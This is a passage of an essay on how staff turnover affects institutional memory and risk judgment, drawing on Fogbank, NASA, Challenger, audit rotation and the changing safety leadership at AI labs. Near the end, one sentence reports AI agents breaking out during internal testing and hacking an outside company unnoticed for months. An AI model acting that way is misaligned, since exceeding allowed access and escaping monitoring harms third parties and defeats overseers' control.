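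These changes came during disputes over the agency's decisions. Reuters mentions staff losses, low morale and fights over vaccines, the abortion pill and drug approvals, and Gardner calls the gene therapy office a battleground for debates on the FDA's flexibility. Flexibility often means accepting weaker evidence for a treatment when patients have few alternatives. A new head could change such decisions because the agency has forgotten why it made them, or because the new head wants a different policy. The appointment dates cannot show which of these happened, or whether the previous head would have made a given decision differently.

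In a hypothetical case, FDA reviewers tell a company that it can test a gene therapy for a rare disease by comparing treated patients with the medical records of untreated ones. Two years later, under a new head, the agency rejects the application and asks for a randomized trial. The company complains that the agency has broken an agreement, and the agency replies that the data were never strong enough. Both could be telling the truth, since the earlier reviewers may have agreed to the method without promising to accept whatever results it produced.

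If the new head did not know about the agreement, showing them the minutes of the earlier meeting should make a difference. They might still reject the application, but they would have to deal with the original reasons. Such mistakes should also make some decisions stricter and others more lenient, because the agency would forget some reasons for leniency and some for caution. If the new head has deliberately changed the policy, the minutes will make little difference, and decisions on similar applications should all move the same way.

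In the model of private lines, lost memory makes holders' lines vary more widely, while a change of policy shifts their center. One rejected application is not enough to tell which has happened, and the rejection could also reflect ordinary variation between two well-informed people. Comparing decisions on many similar applications before and after the new decision-maker arrived would help, as long as the quality of the applications had not changed.

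A deliberate change of policy seems more likely than lost memory to explain any shift on vaccines and the abortion pill. People who know the full history of these products still disagree about them, and Reuters describes Overton as an "America First" ally of the president. Lost memory is more plausible in technical reviews, such as those of gene therapies, where a decision can depend on what reviewers told a company years earlier. The staff losses add to this concern, because the agency's career reviewers may remember such discussions even when its leaders do not.

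Both explanations can be true at once. A new head may deliberately change policy by dropping a requirement, but might have kept it if they had known which past failure led the agency to adopt it. The same question arises when an AI lab revises a threshold soon after a new person takes charge of it.

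## Why do written records not replace the people who leave?

In 2000 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, set out to make a classified material code-named Fogbank. It needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, but the weapons program had stopped producing the material years earlier. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the program had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left, and most of the old production facilities were gone.

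### The missing impurity

Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a new plant. According to a 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead needed an impurity that the old purification method had never fully removed. Nobody had documented this impurity or tested what it did. Once the engineers understood the problem, they worked out the right amount of the impurity and added it in a separate step.

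The original makers may never have known that the impurity mattered. Their process worked because their purification happened to be imperfect. If they didn't know, this knowledge was not lost when they left, and no exit interview would have captured it. A veteran might have recognized the bad batches sooner or warned against changing the purification, but that is speculation.

A risk office could lose a safeguard in the same way. If a reviewer catches problems early only because they overhear the test team, an office move could end that early warning even if everyone still follows every procedure.

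In answers from August 2009, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe but agreed that retirements had complicated the restart. Both may be true, because NNSA could have had the written steps without knowing which properties of the material those steps had produced by accident.

GAO puts most of the blame on management. NNSA recognized in 2000 that it had lost the know-how, and sensibly planned to open the new plant early enough to spend two years relearning the process, experiment in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, money for the pilot plant ran out for a while, and NNSA put off the substitute until 2007, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. A report on lessons from an earlier warhead, the W87, warned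 that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

The first refurbished W76 was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million. Only $22 million of that went to fixing Fogbank production, while $23 million went to the substitute and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant on standby. Lost knowledge made the job harder, but GAO concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay and the extra cost by following its own plan. An organization that knows what it has forgotten can set aside time to relearn it, but Daniel's file looked complete, so he had no warning that anything was missing.

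### What weapons designers could not write down

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a 1995 paper by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on whether the world could forget how to build nuclear weapons. People can copy and store explicit knowledge, so it is hard to lose once it has spread widely. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person and can disappear if nobody practices it. Recovering it may then be no easier than acquiring it the first time.

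*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, draws part of its evidence from attempts to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, took longer than the original project, and ended up with a significantly different design.

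Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Britain struggled even though it had some of the explicit knowledge and several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, perhaps because each of them knew only part of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive, and they accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

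Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories are closer to the work of a risk reviewer. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating an explosion, which is about as complete as a written record of a technical subject gets. The designers insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgment, and only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced. Experts have an interest in describing themselves as irreplaceable, but these designers had been able to check their judgment against nuclear tests, and many were uneasy about relying on simulation alone.

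A risk leader rarely gets a test of that kind, so a successor who inherits only the documents may have trouble finding out how well they understand them. Los Alamos does not seem to rely on stored records alone. Its spring 2026 magazine describes a research center that preserves weapons knowledge and, separately, changes to how the laboratory teaches it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

### NASA's unread lessons

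Most of what Ruth knew was easier to write down than a bomb designer's judgment. NASA has spent decades trying to collect that kind of knowledge. Its Lessons Learned Information System began on paper in 1992 and went online in 1994. It is a searchable database of what projects have learned from their successes and failures.

GAO surveyed NASA's program and project managers in 2001. NASA required them to share important lessons regularly, but only 23 percent had ever entered anything in its lessons-learned database, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). They found the database hard to sift through, and they were busy and reluctant to discuss past mistakes. Most also could not identify lessons in it that were helpful to their own program or project, according to GAO's survey report, *NASA*.

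NASA improved the search function of its lessons learned database and accepted lessons in more formats. Ten years later, for its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 science and space flight projects launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database and 12 (43 percent) had contributed to it. The share who had contributed was 23 percent in 2001, but the two surveys covered different groups of managers, so the increase may not be an improvement. The managers called the database outdated, hard to use and irrelevant to their projects, and said they had too many other demands on their time.

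NASA's centers were contributing few new lessons. From 2005 to 2010 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory contributed nearly 12 a year, but Johnson Space Center, which had managed the shuttle program when NASA lost Columbia, averaged one. More funding did not clearly lead to more lessons. Over three years Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 for this work and contributed five lessons, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35. Glenn's funding also paid for knowledge sharing across the agency, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Glenn.

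Two of the inspector general's findings seem especially relevant to turnover. First, until 2007 NASA required managers to submit lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones, but after that it required them only at the end. A manager who moves on halfway through a long project is gone before the lessons are due. Second, six of NASA's ten centers did not link the lessons to their engineering or management standards, so an engineer could follow the current standard exactly and never come across the failure that explained it.

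NASA may still have learned from past projects even though the database went unread. Managers also had a magazine, training courses and an annual seminar that about a fifth of them attended. The chief engineer still considered the database worth its cost of roughly $780,000 a year, and the audits measured how much people used it, not how many mistakes it could have prevented. Even so, a new risk leader should not assume that colleagues know a lesson just because it was recorded.

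### How churn damages the record

NASA's managers neglected the database even when they stayed in their jobs. Frequent turnover probably worsens this neglect in four ways, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

People who are leaving have little reason to write a good file, because they will not benefit from it and would have to admit which problems they left unsolved. Galan's review raised a similar concern, and the NASA survey found reluctance to discuss mistakes even among people who were not leaving. Leavers plausibly write worse records than stayers, but neither source measured this.

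People who expect to hold a post only briefly gain little from keeping its records in order. The closest evidence comes from *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force* (Lee, 2024), which is based on interviews with 26 civilian employees from eight high-level Air Force organizations. They described workplaces that put other tasks ahead of preserving knowledge, focused on near-term goals, held nobody accountable for lost knowledge and left many processes undocumented. Lee calls this tolerated forgetting because it is unintended but nobody stops it. The interviews support the idea that a short time horizon harms records, but Lee did not compare people with short and long tenures. A long-serving official under pressure to deliver this quarter might neglect records too.

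Newcomers are probably worse than veterans at telling which files matter, though this is an inference. An experienced reviewer may know that one odd memo from two years ago explains the current limit, while a successor has to find that memo among 400. NASA's managers complained that it was hard to tell which files mattered, but many of them were not new. Knowing where to look was also most of the work at the benefits hotline that Ackerman and Halverson studied.

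Reorganization can leave records without an owner. If a lab splits its safety team in two, each half may assume that the other maintains the list of known faults in the tests. The best parallel is Dowell's account of relief valves whose tests were missed after a reorganization. That case concerned a duty rather than a file, so applying it to records is an inference.

Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each change of reviewer loses one in five of the remaining warnings attached to a limit. About half are left after three changes, which take three years if reviewers change annually and fifteen if they serve five-year terms. The loss is also hard to notice, because a list of five warnings looks as complete as a list of ten.

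### A limit with its reason attached

NASA's flight rules are another kind of record, and they suit threshold judgments much better than the database does. They are agreed before a mission and set out what flight controllers should do if equipment fails or a reading passes a limit. The space shuttle's rules typically included a written rationale with the instruction, so controllers didn't have to search for the reason behind a limit.

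A hypothetical example shows why it helps to know the reason for a rule. Astronauts must end a spacewalk when a battery falls to 20 percent, because the trip back to the airlock can use 15 percent and the gauge can read 5 points too high. If engineers install a gauge that is accurate to within 1 point, a controller who knows this reason can see that 16 percent would be enough. If the astronauts are working farther away and the trip back could use 25 percent, the controller can see that 20 percent is dangerously low. A controller who knew only the number would have no reason to change it in either case.

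Naval Reactors, the Navy program that the Columbia investigators admired, likewise records the reason for each technical requirement. The case for this practice rests mainly on reasoning about how it works, because neither organization's safety record can show how much the written reasons contributed. Written reasons can also be bad. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA gave a rationale for flying again after a foam loss, and the chair of the mission management team was able to call it lousy only because NASA had stated it.

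Ruth might have added the page below to Daniel's file after the previous release. Like her original story, it is entirely invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved for release without stronger safeguards. The model scored 41 percent with the automatic grader and 46 percent when two of us regraded it by hand. |
| Limit | Stronger safeguards at 60 percent or more. |
| Reason | In our trial, novices began to get real help from a model at about 65 percent, with answers graded by hand. We took off 5 points to cover variation between runs. Those points do not cover grading errors. |
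| Known weakness of the test | The grader rejects some correct answers that take an unusual route. We have measured this on one model only, so do not just add 5 points to the next one. Regrade it. |
| Dissent | Ines in network security thinks that the tasks are too short to show what a model can do in a long session. I went ahead because the score was far below the limit. I have not tested whether she is right. |
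| Reopen if | A model scores 50 or more with the automatic grader, someone changes the grader or the tasks, or a test with longer sessions gives a clearly higher score. |
| Owner | The release reviewer, or the head of testing while that post is empty. Review within a year even if nothing has changed. |

With this page, Daniel would see that the score of 57 is above the trigger of 50 and order a regrade by hand. He would not have to rely on Ruth's memory or guess the size of the error. If the new score were 62, the lab would add the safeguards, and if it were 58, he would still have a reason to call Ines before approving anything. The trigger is 50 rather than 55 because the error has been measured only once, at 5 points, and could be larger for the next model.

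The page also has to be somewhere Daniel will look. It would be difficult to miss if Ruth attached it to the limit in the release policy, but it could easily go unread in a general database of lessons, as many of NASA's lessons did.

### When the reasons lapse

A detailed record can also do harm if people keep following it after the reasons for it no longer apply. NNSA had this problem when it refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb. It tested the bomb against the military's original requirements from the 1960s and found that it could not reuse one of the old materials. NNSA began to develop a replacement material, which put the work $11 million over budget, and then could not produce it.

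One of those requirements described conditions in which the military no longer used the bomb. According to GAO, the military should have reviewed it in 2001 and 2002. US Strategic Command told NNSA two years later that the requirement was unnecessary, but it wasn't formally changed for another two years, in March 2006. NNSA could then use the original material.

In this case the written requirement had survived four decades of staff changes, and the engineers followed it. They could not drop it because it belonged to the military. A recorded rationale might have led someone to ask sooner whether the bomb still had to work in those conditions, but it would not have been enough without an owner who had the authority to cancel the requirement and a deadline for reviewing it.

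Ruth's page could become outdated in the same way. Suppose the lab repairs the grader, but colleagues have taught a later reviewer to add 5 points to every score. The reviewer would then read an accurate score of 56 as 61, and the lab would delay a release for no good reason. The page lists a change of grader as grounds for reopening, but that works only if whoever repairs the grader tells the page's owner. The yearly review is meant to catch changes that nobody reports.

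## When does turnover improve judgment?

An experienced person's judgment, like a written rule, can outlast the reasons for it. The B61 bomb's testing requirement was one such rule. Someone who has approved the same fault ten times may stop seeing it as a fault, and a successor who sees it for the first time might stop the launch.

Turnover seems to help most when the new leader knows the work but has no stake in the earlier decisions, and when experienced colleagues stay. Replacing one insider with another changes little, judging by companies that must change their lead auditor every five years.

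### How engineers came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them at all.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept damage to these rings. They first found it after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. They worked out a cause, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that the second ring was a backup. Then they approved more flights and used each success as part of the case for the next. On a 1985 flight, a primary ring failed to seal and the gas damaged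 the backup too. The shuttle kept flying while engineers studied the problem.

Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed yet. In Vaughan's account, the people involved followed NASA's procedures for reviewing risk rather than recklessly breaking rules, and each decision looked consistent with the one before.

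The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 38 percent.

Ruth, the reviewer in the invented AI lab, could have drifted in the same way. If she had released models that scored 52, 55 and 58 without any known harm, she might have begun to think the limit of 60 was overcautious. Daniel, who took the limit at face value, would then have been the safer reviewer.

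But the objection to Challenger's launch also came from experience. The night before, Thiokol engineers who had worked on the rings for years advised against launching in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers' charts showed ring damage on both warm and cold days but left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found damage on only 4 of the 21 launched at 61°F or above, but on every one launched in colder weather. A newcomer might have asked about the missing flights, though that is speculation.

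A new manager would also have inherited a thick file of calculations and records of successful flights, all supporting the official view that the damage was acceptable. They could easily have adopted this mistaken view while learning the job, as with foam loss before the Columbia accident.

### March's model

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a simulation to show how a group of people who learn from one another can get stuck, and how newcomers can free them. The organization has a "code", meaning the beliefs it holds in its rules, procedures and norms. The simulation runs like this:

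1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each of which can go one of two ways. Fifty people start with random beliefs. On each fact a person is equally likely to be right, be wrong or have no opinion. The code starts with no opinions.
2. In every round, people compare their beliefs with the code. Where the two differ and the code has an opinion, a person switches to the code's view with a fixed probability, the socialization rate.
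3. The code learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. The larger the majority among them against the code's view of a fact, the more likely the code is to change.
4. The rounds repeat. Nobody ever checks a fact directly.

The code improves at first, because it is updated to match the beliefs of the best-informed people, and everyone else then adopts it. But this process removes the disagreements that lead to improvements in the code. In the end everyone shares the same beliefs, including the false ones, and nothing in the organization can correct them. Organizations whose members adopt the code slowly end up knowing more, because people with a correct minority view hold it long enough for it to become part of the code.

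Turnover is another way to keep some disagreement. In March's model, each person had a fixed chance per round of being replaced by someone with random beliefs. Moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 rounds when people adopted it quickly. When they adopted it slowly, turnover made the code less accurate because people left before they had learned much. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* likewise found that a little turnover offsets some of the harm from fast socialization.

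The newcomers in March's model knew less on average than the people they replaced, and helped only because they thought differently. This benefit takes time, because newcomers with random beliefs are right about roughly 10 of the 30 facts, and a code that is right about 21 could almost never learn anything from them. Newcomers become useful once they have absorbed most of the code but still disagree with it on a point where it is wrong. In a risk office, such a newcomer would be someone who has read the old files and doubts one of them.

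The benefit is largest when the world changes. In one version of the model, each fact had a 2 percent chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code became more accurate at first, then declined until it was no better than chance, because members who all agreed had no way to adapt. When a tenth of the members left each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. AI labs work with fast-changing systems, so this result may apply better to them than to an old refinery, but that is an inference from a very simple model.

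The effect of turnover also depends on whom the organization hires. March warned that recruits whose beliefs already match the organization's code bring much less variety. A lab that always promotes the reviewer's deputy would keep more of its knowledge but gain less from replacing the reviewer.

Some features of the model make turnover look better than it would in a risk-owning role. In the model, the people who know more than the code can be identified, whereas a release committee often can't tell which of two reviewers is right. The model also has no disasters, so a novice's mistakes reduce knowledge only a little. Moderate turnover could improve the code, but it always lowered individuals' average knowledge. If a go/no-go call depends on what one person knows that day, an organization could be harmed by the loss of individual knowledge long before it benefits from a better code.

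### Rotating crews on aircraft carriers

High-reliability organizations run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied a kind with high turnover, the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months. The other two kinds of organization in their research, electric utilities and air traffic control, emphasize stable teams.

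One of their examples is the gear that stops a plane as it lands. Crews must set four engines for the weight and speed of each incoming plane, and a bad setting can send the plane into the sea. By April 1987, planes had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier Enterprise, which took about a million settings. The ship had no record of losing a plane to a wrong setting.

When operators call out the settings, up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening, and they know enough about one another's jobs to notice a mistake. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations in the right circumstances, and nobody punishes a sailor for being wrong.

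Rochlin and colleagues credit several arrangements for keeping know-how aboard. Many chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, spend long careers in one specialty and circulate among similar ships. Officers outrank them but must learn the details of the work from them. Many officers have also served on other carriers. Replacements keep arriving even during a deployment, so the ship rarely starts over with a new crew except after a major refit. Training never stops, and almost everyone is both learning a job and teaching one.

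The researchers believe rotation even makes the ships more reliable, because it prevents complacency. Young officers question the routines and old chiefs defend them, so crews keep re-examining how they work. But the researchers also saw that the Navy often loses an individual's improvements before others can adopt them. When it cut one ship's preparation for deployment by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly increased.

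The researchers did not compare these ships with carriers that had stable crews, so they could not measure whether rotation helped. They also concentrated on flight operations, and *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that these may not represent the whole organization. Navigation, for example, is a separate task, and the Enterprise had recently run aground on a rock off San Diego despite its excellent record with landing gear. Rochlin and colleagues thought a difficult exercise might have been partly responsible.

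A small risk team has few of an aircraft carrier's protections against the effects of turnover. If its only reviewer leaves, there may be no equivalent of a chief petty officer to teach the next one, and no sister ship to supply a replacement who has done similar work. The team also gets much less practice. A carrier handles 8,000 to 10,000 landings on a typical deployment, while a reviewer who handles four model releases a year and leaves after 40 months would make about 13 decisions. A lab that copied the Navy's rotation without its teachers and constant practice would probably get mostly the drawbacks of turnover.

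### Forced rotation of audit partners

A lead audit partner heads the outside accountants who check a company's financial statements. The job resembles risk review because the partner must judge evidence from people who want a favorable answer. Since 2002, US law has required the lead partner to leave a client after five years and stay away for another five. Regulators hope a new partner will be more independent and take a fresh look.

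Gipper, Hail and Leuz tested this in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using data on US public companies between 2008 and 2014 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse late in a partner's term, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved them. After a forced rotation, auditors worked more hours and charged lower fees, but both changes reversed later in the new partner's term.

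Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025), in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, found much the same in Australia between 2004 and 2023. They studied accruals, the accounting entries that cover timing gaps between earnings and cash and leave room for both honest mistakes and manipulation. When a company kept its audit firm and only the partner changed, the quality of these entries was about the same in the new partner's first year as before, and it stayed level from the second year to the fifth.

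Biswas and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed findings on a new audit partner's first years. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found that US companies discovered more past misstatements after a change of partner. Kuang and colleagues found limited evidence that companies were also more likely to issue misstated accounts in a new partner's first years. Both findings could be true, since a new partner may catch a predecessor's error and then miss a new one.

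Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors in China made more corrections in a new partner's first year, and also in the departing partner's last. The departing partners apparently wanted to fix problems before a successor could find them. At Texas City, by contrast, employees described managers who left slow-developing problems for whoever came next. People may fix problems before leaving if they expect someone to check their work soon, but neglect them if the consequences are years away.

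Research on five-year limits cannot show what happens when an audit partner stays for ten years. Australian studies from before the limit found lower audit quality when a partner had served for more than seven years. One of them, by Carey and Simnett, linked the decline to firms outside the six largest.

Partner rotation may have little effect partly because audit firms work hard to limit the disruption. Gipper and colleagues found evidence that the incoming partner "shadows" the outgoing one before taking over. This passes on knowledge of the client, but it could also teach the new partner to see the client as the old one did.

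Changing the whole audit firm makes a larger difference than changing only the partner. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) examined the issues that auditors in 29 European countries listed as most significant in their reports. The lists changed considerably when a company got a new audit firm but only slightly when it got a new partner. The new lists weren't necessarily better, but in Australia the quality of accruals rose from the second year after a change of firm, and Biswas and colleagues found similar results when they compared those years with the old partner's last years. That fits March's model, in which outsiders have to learn before they can help. But companies often choose when to change firms, so other changes at the company could explain some of the improvement.

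Figures on corrected accounts are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The PCAOB (2025) reported that about 3 percent of companies a year had to make a serious correction to their published accounts. Just under 30 percent of these corrections came within a year of a change of auditor, though only 11 percent of companies changed auditors in an average year. This implies a correction rate of roughly 8 percent after a change and 2.4 percent otherwise. New auditors may have found old errors, or companies in trouble may have been more likely to change auditors.

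Poor work can also cause turnover. *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, links changes of partner before the five-year limit to serious audit problems, such as corrected accounts or bad inspection results. The link disappeared when a retirement, promotion or similar event explained the change. Replacing someone who keeps missing faults is the simplest way for turnover to improve judgment. Silicon Valley Bank had good reason to replace its first risk officer, although it handled the replacement badly.

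### Moving examiners and inspectors

Bank supervisors worry that examiners who deal with the same managers for years will grow too close to them. GAO's *big bank regulators at risk of influence* (2019) lists rotation as one of the protections at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest US banks. The OCC also has different staff review an examination's findings before sending its conclusions to the bank, which does not require anyone to leave.

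The FDIC, Signature Bank's federal supervisor, rotates the examiners in charge of large banks but had no such rule for the case managers who oversee them, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Banking Dive quotes GAO's warning that long-serving case managers "risk developing close relationships with institution management". Rotation may also broaden examiners' expertise, which was one reason the inspector general of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommended a formal rotation policy, according to JD Supra's *CFPB limits examiner term limits to five years*.

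The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear sites. In a 1997 paper, NRC staff described the length of these assignments as a balance between objectivity and continuity of expertise. The NRC's 2013 policy limited each assignment to seven years but did not limit how many sites an inspector could cover in a career. Under the NRC's 2026 instructions for fuel facilities, resident inspectors must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. A new inspector typically overlaps with the previous one for about three months.

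| Role | Longest assignment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lead audit partner, US | 5 years with one client | Biswas and colleagues |
| Key audit partner, EU | 7 years with one client, less in some countries | Federsel |
| Audit firm, EU | 10 years with one client, with some extensions | Federsel |
| Lead examiner of a large bank, OCC | 5 years at one bank | GAO |
| Resident nuclear inspector | 7 years per tour under the 2013 policy | NRC |

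These rules require people to stop working with a particular institution, but not necessarily to leave their profession. An OCC examiner who moves to another bank still knows how to read a weak loan book, and the old bank gets an examiner with experience elsewhere. An AI lab cannot rotate its only release reviewer this way because it has no second lab to send them to, but an outside body that reviewed several labs could rotate its reviewers among them.

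The argument for rotating examiners and inspectors is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measured results. The bank rating studies did not compare new examiners with experienced ones. The new team examining Silicon Valley Bank was also larger and more specialized, so the effect of turnover cannot be isolated. The drawbacks are easier to document. For example, the FDIC could not find a qualified successor when the term of Signature Bank's lead examiner ended.

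### Pace, overlap and who leaves together

Frequent turnover leaves newcomers little time to use what they learn. In interviews that Biswas and colleagues cite, US audit partners thought they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. A partner who needs all three would have four years of full understanding under a seven-year limit, two under a five-year limit, and none under a two-year limit. OpenAI's one-year terms for its safety advisers look short by this standard, although renewals could lengthen them and an adviser from inside the company would already know a good deal.

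Nobody has established how long is too long for a risk leader to stay in the job. The Australian finding about audit partners who served more than seven years is a hint, but it comes from another profession. The right rate of turnover probably also depends on how fast the work changes, as it did in March's simulation.

Overlap between an outgoing risk leader and a successor passes on useful facts, but it can also pass on the outgoing leader's judgments. Daniel would have learned in a few weeks with Ruth that the grader rejects some correct answers. After three years as her deputy, he might also have learned which objections she considered safe to ignore. A newcomer needs the facts behind past decisions but should be free to disagree with those decisions.

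It also matters who else is leaving. Gipper and colleagues found that when several members of an audit team started at a client together, the change seemed more disruptive and more likely to affect audit quality. The carriers avoid this by replacing people continuously. For a small lab, losing the release reviewer and the head of testing in the same month could be much worse than losing them a year apart, because with a gap, the one who stayed could teach the other's successor.

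When departures are staggered, the remaining members may ignore the newcomer, as they tended to do with a lone replacement in Kyle Lewis's experiment. A new reviewer therefore needs enough authority to reopen an old judgment, such as the power to order a regrade without first proving the earlier score wrong.

The value of turnover also depends on why it happens. In March's model, newcomers arrive with random beliefs, so some are right where the organizational code is wrong. A company that removes a reviewer for blocking releases and then hires someone more lenient has chosen in advance which way the new judgment will differ. Even a competent successor who overlaps for a long time with experienced colleagues will know why the last reviewer was removed, and so may be less willing to block a release.

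## Who has held the risk roles at AI labs, and for how long?

OpenAI has had three heads of preparedness since December 2023, and none of them held the post for a full year. The post may now be vacant. At Anthropic, the same person seems to have been Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024. Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have named anyone to a comparable post.

OpenAI did not announce several of its changes, so some dates below are approximate. For current holders, time in post runs to early December 2026, assuming they have not left.

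| Post | Holder | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Aleksander Mądry | December 2023 or earlier to July 2024 | At least 7 months |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to late March 2025 | 8 months |
| | *Nobody named* | Late March 2025 to February 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| | *Nobody named* | Since the end of July 2026 | 4 months |
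| Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | Unclear |
| | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | About 2 years |
| | Saachi Jain | Since July 2026, at first as interim head | 5 months |
| Chair of the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Sandhini Agarwal | From about February 2025, for a one-year term | Unclear |
| | *Nobody named* | Since the first term ended | Unclear |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Sam McCandlish | Until October 2024 | About a year at most |
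| | Jared Kaplan | Since October 2024 | 26 months |

### Three heads of preparedness

The Preparedness team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and design ways to prevent one. OpenAI moved its first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. The Information first reported the move in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Candela took over the title, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, began managing the team's daily work.

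Candela left the role just as quietly. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, he wrote on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had become an "intern" three weeks earlier, on a team applying AI to healthcare. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

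PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised the post on December 27, 2025, and Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025) gives the salary as $550,000. It seems fairer to count the whole gap before then as a vacancy, which makes it longer than the eight months that Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer. The advertised duties included preparing the company's framework for tracking dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI had relied on all year, so somebody had to do the job in the meantime. If OpenAI instead abolished the post in March and recreated it in December, the vacancy lasted only a month or two.

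All three heads of preparedness stayed at OpenAI when they left the post, so colleagues could still consult them. Scandinaro moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI. The spokesperson expected Candela to remain involved in preparedness "in some capacity".

Scandinaro can't have had a normal handover, because Candela had been doing another job for most of a year. Scandinaro came from Anthropic, and so probably knew the field well but not the history of OpenAI's tests and limits. FDIC officials thought it took an examiner at least six months to get to know a large bank. If getting to know a lab takes about as long, Scandinaro left the post at about the time that knowledge would have started to be useful.

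### The head of safety systems

Johannes Heidecke stayed much longer. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The job covered alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Unlike the heads of preparedness, both Weng and Heidecke left the company.

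When Heidecke left in July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one. On August 18, a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", which may mean the appointment had become permanent or may just be a shorter title.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the merger would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Both could be right, because a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model may hear about a problem sooner but may find it harder to tell their shared boss to stop.

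A few weeks after Heidecke left, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. The breakout had gone unnoticed for months, so it probably began while Heidecke and Scandinaro were still in their posts. The timing therefore doesn't show that turnover caused the failure.

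### One-year terms at the Safety Advisory Group

The leadership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which recommends safeguards for new models, rotates in one-year terms. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that this balances "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives."

By mid-April 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, the group's first chair, had held the role for two months. Agarwal had been at OpenAI for five years and so brought plenty of institutional memory. The spokesperson described the role as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgments about which safeguards were necessary.

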